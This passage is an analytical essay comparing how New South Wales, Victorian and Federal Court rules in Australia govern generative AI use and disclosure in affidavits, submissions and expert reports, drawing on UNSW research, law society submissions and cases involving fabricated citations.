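The court relies on existing obligations to protect confidential material. People must not enter information into an AI tool if this would breach a suppression order, legal privilege, a duty of confidence or the *Harman* undertaking. A secure tool reduces the risk of a leak but does not prevent other breaches. If a law firm puts an opponent's documents into a private AI system and later uses the system's output in a different case, it may have broken its undertaking to use them only for the first case, even though nobody outside the firm saw them. The court acknowledges that certainty about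 such limits may be "inconvenient or even quite difficult" to achieve, and says this may influence whether people use AI in litigation.

### "Restricted" and "permitted" guidance

In its November 2025 report, the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession classed Australian court guidance as "restricted" where a court had put specific limits on generative AI beyond people's existing obligations, and "permitted" where people could use it as long as they met those obligations. It classed the New South Wales bodies as restricted and the Victorian Supreme and County Courts as permitted, along with Queensland's courts. It did not classify the Federal Court, which was still considering its approach.

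These labels describe limits on use and give little information about disclosure. The Centre put Victoria and Queensland in the same group, although Victoria encouraged disclosure at the time and Queensland's guidelines for non-lawyers did not require it.

The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession includes both 2026 practice notes in its June 2026 list without comment, and does not appear to have classified them. Both seem closer to "permitted", since neither court forbids generative AI for a whole type of document, although Victoria bans using one AI tool to verify another and the Federal Court's disclosure rules add to existing duties. Legg does not appear to have commented publicly on either note, and his published assessment of the Australian rules predates both.

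### One affidavit under three sets of rules

Suppose a solicitor interviews a witness to a fight outside a pub and writes in the notes, "seemed drunk, a bit unsteady". The solicitor then asks a generative AI program to draft an affidavit from the notes. The draft reads, "He was visibly intoxicated and had difficulty standing."

| | New South Wales | Victoria | Federal Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the affidavit with AI | Forbidden | Allowed, with particular caution | Allowed, if the affidavit reflects the witness's own recollection, knowledge or experience |
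| Disclosure | The affidavit must state that AI did not generate its content | Only if the court asks, unless silence would mislead | Probably required at the start of the affidavit |
| Entering the notes into an AI program | Paragraph 9A applies if they contain restricted material | Not into a public tool if they are confidential; check the terms of a closed one | Only if consistent with confidentiality, privilege and court orders |

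In New South Wales, the solicitor could use AI to arrange the events by date, but not to draft the affidavit. Correcting the sentence about drunkenness would probably not be enough, because AI would still have generated the rest. The Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that New South Wales has amended its civil procedure rules and standard affidavit form to include the statement that AI was not used. If a solicitor ignored the ban, a witness who didn't know about the AI could therefore swear to something false.

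In Victoria, the solicitor may use the draft but must make sure the final version is in the witness's own words. The solicitor would go through it with the witness and replace the program's sentence with something like "he seemed drunk and a bit unsteady". The solicitor should also keep the first draft, because the court may ask which parts AI produced and how the solicitor checked them.

The Federal Court's rules require the same care with the witness's account, but it is less certain whether the solicitor must disclose that a program helped write it. The rule about summarised or analysed information may not apply if the witness is relying on memory rather than the notes, but the rule about admissibility and use probably does, because a judge might give less weight to an account that a program had worded. If the program also summarised the pub's security logs and the witness relied on that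 summary to say when the fight began, the solicitor would clearly have to disclose it. The disclosure would need only a sentence or two, identifying the paragraphs the program drafted and explaining that it worked from the solicitor's interview notes.

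## Legg's assessment of restriction and disclosure

Legg does not appear to have published a view on whether courts should restrict generative AI or require people to disclose its use. The fullest discussion from his Centre is the January 2025 submission to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, whose unnamed researchers may or may not include him. They doubted that bans were necessary and opposed a general duty to disclose AI use. They thought disclosure requirements should depend on how much risk the use creates.

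### The case for and against a general duty

The researchers from the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession and UNSW accept that disclosure can help a judge decide how much weight to give a document, especially one from a person without legal training. Suppose a tenant with no lawyer files ten confidently worded pages on contract law. A judge who knows that a chatbot wrote them will not assume the tenant understands the argument, and can ask at the hearing what the tenant wants. The researchers also concede that a general duty to disclose may be a straightforward way to find the risky uses.

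Legg's main objection to a duty to disclose AI use is that AI is now part of ordinary software, including Microsoft Word and the systems law firms use to fill in court forms. People who don't know they are using AI can't disclose it, and courts would struggle to enforce the duty. Reporting harmless uses would add to the cost of litigation and might put people off using AI at all.

Two cases in the Centre's report illustrate the problem. In *Murray v Victoria*, a 2025 native title claim, a junior solicitor working remotely compiled citations with Google Scholar, and most were false or incorrect. Justice Murphy warned about AI hallucination and ordered the firm to pay the resulting costs. Few solicitors would think to disclose a Google Scholar search. In *Finch v The Heat Group* (2024), a self-represented litigant gave the court 24 authorities that did not support her case, many of them invented.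 She said someone else had prepared the list and denied knowing about any AI use. A duty to disclose would have depended on her knowing, or admitting, where the list came from.

These objections are strong against a duty covering all AI, the subject of the Commission's inquiry. They are weaker against a duty limited to generative AI that writes the substance of a document, because someone who asks ChatGPT to draft submissions knows they have done it. SC Gen 23 already excludes spelling, formatting and ordinary search tools for this reason, although the distinction is harder to make when the same word processor corrects a sentence and offers to rewrite the page.

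### Disclosure in proportion to risk

The researchers want formal disclosure requirements to be proportionate to the risk in "particular types of matters and scenarios", and want courts to review them as the technology and people's skill with it improve. They do not list the documents the requirements should cover. Elsewhere in the submission, they describe a use as high-risk if the output has to be correct but people have little oversight of it or cannot understand how the system produced it.

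On that test, a lawyer who asks a program to put 12 known events in date order would have little to disclose, because anyone can check the result in a few minutes. An accountant who relies on a program's analysis of 40,000 transactions would have much more to disclose. The Federal Court's 2026 rule is close to this idea, since it requires disclosure for some evidence but not routinely for submissions.

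The person filing the document has to assess the risk first. A lawyer can probably do that, but a self-represented litigant who trusts a chatbot may sincerely think there is no risk, and that litigant's disclosure would help the judge most.

The researchers ask more of courts than of litigants. They think it is "imperative" for courts to disclose when they use AI, even for routine filing, because courts promote the rule of law. The disclosure can be limited to the type of system and where the court uses it, so a page on the court's website might be enough. They add that judges should disclose their AI use if lawyers must. Judge Dann did so in *LJY* by explaining in the published reasons ChatGPT's output about the nonexistent case.

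The researchers cite the New South Wales guidelines for judges as an example, but those rely mostly on restriction. Judges may not use generative AI to formulate their reasons, analyse evidence or proofread a draft judgment, so they have much less to disclose.

### Singapore and Illinois

The researchers describe two alternatives to mandatory disclosure. Singapore's courts issued a guide in October 2024 that lets people use generative AI for court documents without disclosing it. Users must check and adapt the output and verify it against sources known to be accurate. They must also be ready to tell the court which parts AI generated and how they checked them. The court may require a declaration that they complied with the guide, and may direct them to make it in an affidavit, which makes a false answer much more serious.

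This approach avoids thousands of routine disclosures and still lets judges investigate, but a judge needs a reason to ask. An invented case name may provide one, but a real case cited for a point it does not support may not. Victoria's 2026 practice note takes almost the same approach as Singapore. The submission was not the only possible influence, since the Victorian Law Reform Commission found similar rules in New Zealand and the Caribbean. The Commission also found courts that require disclosure from the start, including Canada's Federal Court and some federal district courts in California, Texas and Pennsylvania.

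The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in effect since 1 January 2025, does not require disclosure. It encourages judges and court users to explore AI within existing legal and ethical limits. A court can penalise a lawyer or self-represented litigant for submissions with no basis in law or fact, whether or not they used AI. The researchers present this as relying on existing rules rather than AI-specific ones. That is mostly right, but the Commission also quotes an AI-specific Illinois requirement that users "thoroughly review AI-generated content" before submitting it.

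Illinois's model is closer than Singapore's to Legg's 2024 argument that lawyers' existing duties already cover false AI output. The researchers do not choose between the two, but they set out advantages only for Singapore's.

### Why people fail to check

Both models depend on people verifying what they file. In their *UNSW Law Journal* article, Legg and colleagues examine why lawyers and self-represented litigants often don't. One reason is automation bias. A lawyer might read a junior colleague's memo sceptically but accept a program's answer because software seems less likely to make mistakes. The lawyer in *JNE24* appears to have trusted a program for this reason.

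Verification drift affects people who start out careful. Armin Alimardani, the article's third author, coined the term after a University of Wollongong study that he describes in LSJ's *The sirens song of genai*. He taught law students to use generative AI responsibly, with practical exercises on verifying its output, and then encouraged them to use it in an assignment about autonomous vehicles. Of the 72 students, 28 let him study their work.

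Wholly invented sources were rare. More often, students cited a real source for a claim it did not support. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. In the source, that figure applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Alimardani missed several such errors when he first read the assignments, and found them only by spending hours on each one. He thinks users come to trust the text because it is fluent and mostly accurate.

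The study shows that trained students left errors in their work, but it doesn't show that drift caused them. The students were volunteers from one class, and Alimardani reports no comparison group. He calls drift only a possible explanation, and some students may have run out of time. The assignment also required each student to explain in a note how they had used AI, so these students submitted mistakes even though they had disclosed their use.

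The article's abstract lists four possible remedies (education, certification, sanctions and prohibition) but does not rank them, so it does not show whether Legg and colleagues favour or reject any of them.

In work he wrote alone, Alimardani supports educating lawyers. He thinks guidelines like those in New South Wales are useful but insufficient, and that lawyers need hands-on training, which may have to be mandatory. His results complicate this view, because his students had received some hands-on training. He also suggests that lawyers study cases in which their peers filed false material.

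In its submission, the Centre suggests making technology a fifth compulsory field in solicitors' continuing education. Solicitors in New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia must complete ten units a year, with at least one in each of the four existing fields. The researchers also propose a technology certificate that lawyers could show to clients and courts, and point to LTC4, a British not-for-profit organisation that has issued more than 38,000 certificates. Neither proposal would reach self-represented litigants, for whom the researchers recommend more targeted communication and training.

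### The Centre's 2025 recommendations

Ten months after the submission, the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession recommended in *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* that Australian courts and tribunals harmonise their approaches, standardise the wording of AI disclosures, and put a verification statement or checkbox on relevant forms and documents. It also recommended short, plain-language guides for self-represented litigants, and early screening for documents that might contain hallucinations. The Centre's announcement of the report names Vicki McNamara as the research lead, which is another reason not to treat these recommendations as Legg's personal position.

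The recommendation to standardise disclosure wording is better understood as a response to courts that already had different disclosure rules than as support for a blanket duty, which the submission opposed. A court can standardise the wording without requiring everyone to use it, and in the same report the Centre advises lawyers to disclose AI use where court rules require it "or where appropriate".

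Whether the checkbox is a departure depends on its wording. A box that reads "I have checked that every authority in this document exists and supports the point I cite it for" could apply to everyone. It would not reveal whether they had used AI, and it would fit the researchers' preference for rules that do not single out a technology. If only people who used AI had to tick it, as with the confirmation in paragraph 16 of SC Gen 23, it would also disclose their use. The Centre does not specify which version it means.

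A universal version seems better because it addresses the actual problem and does not require people to know what counts as AI. *Bottrill v Graham (No 2)*, a 2025 case in the New South Wales District Court, shows why putting the confirmation on the form might help. A self-represented defendant filed AI-written submissions that cited imaginary cases and rules, and did not include the confirmation that the practice note required. She told Judge Gibson that she had very little time and was deeply distressed. A checkbox would at least have shown her the requirement. It would not have given her the time or skill to meet it, and someone affected by verification drift might tick the box honestly.

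#### Disclosure without verification: *Wang v Moutidis*

In *Wang v Moutidis*, decided by Victoria's County Court in August 2025, the self-represented defendant told the court that he had used AI to write his closing submissions. The court's guidelines then encouraged such disclosure. The submissions still contained fabricated quotations from expert reports, cases that did not exist, and arguments that were irrelevant or legally wrong.

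Judge Kirton had "little confidence" in the document and instead decided the case on what the defendant had said in court. The disclosure helped explain the errors and supported the decision to set the document aside. But it did not correct the false quotations, and the judge still had to work out which parts were unreliable. The defendant was fortunate that he could also put his case in person. A tribunal deciding a case on the papers might have had nothing else to consider.

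In *Luck v Principal Registrar* (2024), an applicant in the Federal Court told the judge that she had used AI to help with her documents and apologised in advance for any inaccurate citations. At least one of the cases did not exist, and despite her disclosure, the judge was left to check the citations. The Centre concluded from *Wang* that disclosure "does not excuse inaccuracies", which fits the submission's emphasis on responsible use.

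Legg's advice to litigants is more demanding than disclosure. In his September 2025 article, he told them to look up every case they plan to cite to check that it exists and that the AI summary of it is accurate. At a UNSW summit in March 2026, Legg, Felicity Bell and McNamara discussed false citations, unverified reasoning and defective filings. UNSW's *Legal leaders confront AI at 2026 Summit* (2026) reports that the session highlighted the need for "clear professional safeguards", but the brief account does not specify whether these should include disclosure.

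### The Law Society of NSW and the Law Council

The profession's main representative bodies looked for a position between the New South Wales and Victorian rules. In June 2025, the Law Society of NSW, which represents the state's solicitors, wrote to the Law Council about the Federal Court's plans. The society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Court of Australia* (2025) proposes a hybrid of general principles for every use of generative AI and specific disclosure rules for certain documents. The society argues that principles can survive changes in technology and fit lawyers' existing duties, while disclosure provides some reassurance when people are still uncertain about the technology.

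The Law Society thinks evidence and expert reports need these extra safeguards. As an alternative to the New South Wales rule on affidavits, it suggests a standard declaration that the affidavit records the witness's own knowledge. This would address wording supplied by a lawyer as well as by a chatbot. For expert reports, it suggests either prior approval or disclosure, with a declaration naming the tool and affirming that the opinion is independent, verified and free from AI bias. Requiring experts to affirm freedom from AI bias is too demanding, because they can check a calculation or a reference but usually cannot establish that a commercial model is unbiased.

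The letter is also more permissive about affidavits than the attached 2024 discussion paper, which said that witnesses should produce them without generative AI.

Eleven days later, the Law Council of Australia adopted the hybrid as its preliminary view in *Artificial intelligence use in the Federal Court of Australia* (2025). It would require disclosure where AI use might mislead people about a document's origin or reliability. It advised caution about other broad disclosure duties, except where the author had not verified the content. It expected AI to become so common in early drafts that detailed disclosures would be a burden, while a standard disclaimer on most documents would have no real significance.

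The main positions compare as follows:

| | The Centre's submission | Law Society of NSW | Law Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to disclose | No; disclosure in proportion to risk | No; disclosure in identified circumstances | No; disclosure where AI use might mislead or the content is unverified |
| Self-represented litigants | Disclosure can help the court; more targeted training | Strongly encourage disclosure | Require disclosure, at the least |
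| Affidavits | Unclear whether a ban is necessary | Possible declaration of the witness's own knowledge | No generative AI, with limited exceptions |
| Expert reports | Existing obligations may be enough | Prior approval or disclosure, with a declaration | Disclosure, but no AI for the opinion itself; caution about requiring leave |

The Law Society's hybrid is closer to the submission. Both would limit disclosure to the situations that need it and prefer rules that apply regardless of technology, although the Law Society is more specific about when disclosure should be required. It is also more willing to consider requiring prior approval for experts, which the researchers doubted was necessary.

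The Law Council agrees with the researchers about the drawbacks of a blanket duty but is much stricter with self-represented litigants. It wants them to disclose any use of generative AI in material they prepare without a lawyer, and asks whether courts should prohibit such use. One reason to treat them differently is that they have no professional duties for a court to rely on. But the people least likely to know about the rule would find it hardest to follow, and *Wang* suggests that the rule alone would do little to improve accuracy.

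On affidavits, the Law Council's position is closer to Legg's than to the submission's. The Law Council worries that generative AI will replace a witness's words and present a misleading account. Legg similarly warns that suggested wording can affect what a witness remembers, but that does not mean he supports the Law Council's proposed restriction.

The Law Council is also more doubtful than the Centre about verification statements. It suggests that the New South Wales form might be suitable, but points out that barristers often rely on solicitors' work and may not know how it was done. A barrister can personally check 20 citations, but would find it much harder to certify that a solicitor's summary of a million documents is accurate. This is a good reason to limit a universal checkbox to legal authorities and references to evidence, which the person signing can look up.

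The Centre's report lists Juliana Warner, then the Law Council's president, as a member of its advisory board. The Law Council cites the Centre's submission for examples of self-represented litigants filing false material, but not for its position on disclosure.

### National consistency

All these groups want Australian courts to take a more consistent approach. The Centre's researchers warned that lawyers, parties and witnesses could be allowed to use a tool in one court but not another. The Law Society and the Law Council proposed that the Council of Chief Justices refer the matter to its Harmonisation of Rules Committee, which could draft standard rules and forms for every participating court.

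That has not produced a common rule. In September 2026, Williams and colleagues still described separate approaches in each jurisdiction, with the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, the latest to issue its own guidance. Supporters of consistency also disagree about which rule to adopt, as the split between the South Australian and Western Australian law societies showed.

Expert reports may be the easiest place to introduce a shared disclosure rule. New South Wales, Victoria and the Federal Court all require experts to disclose AI use in at least some circumstances. Australian courts already have a harmonised code of conduct for expert witnesses, which the Law Council suggested amending to cover AI. Courts could add the rule to that code without first settling whether a witness may use ChatGPT to draft an affidavit.
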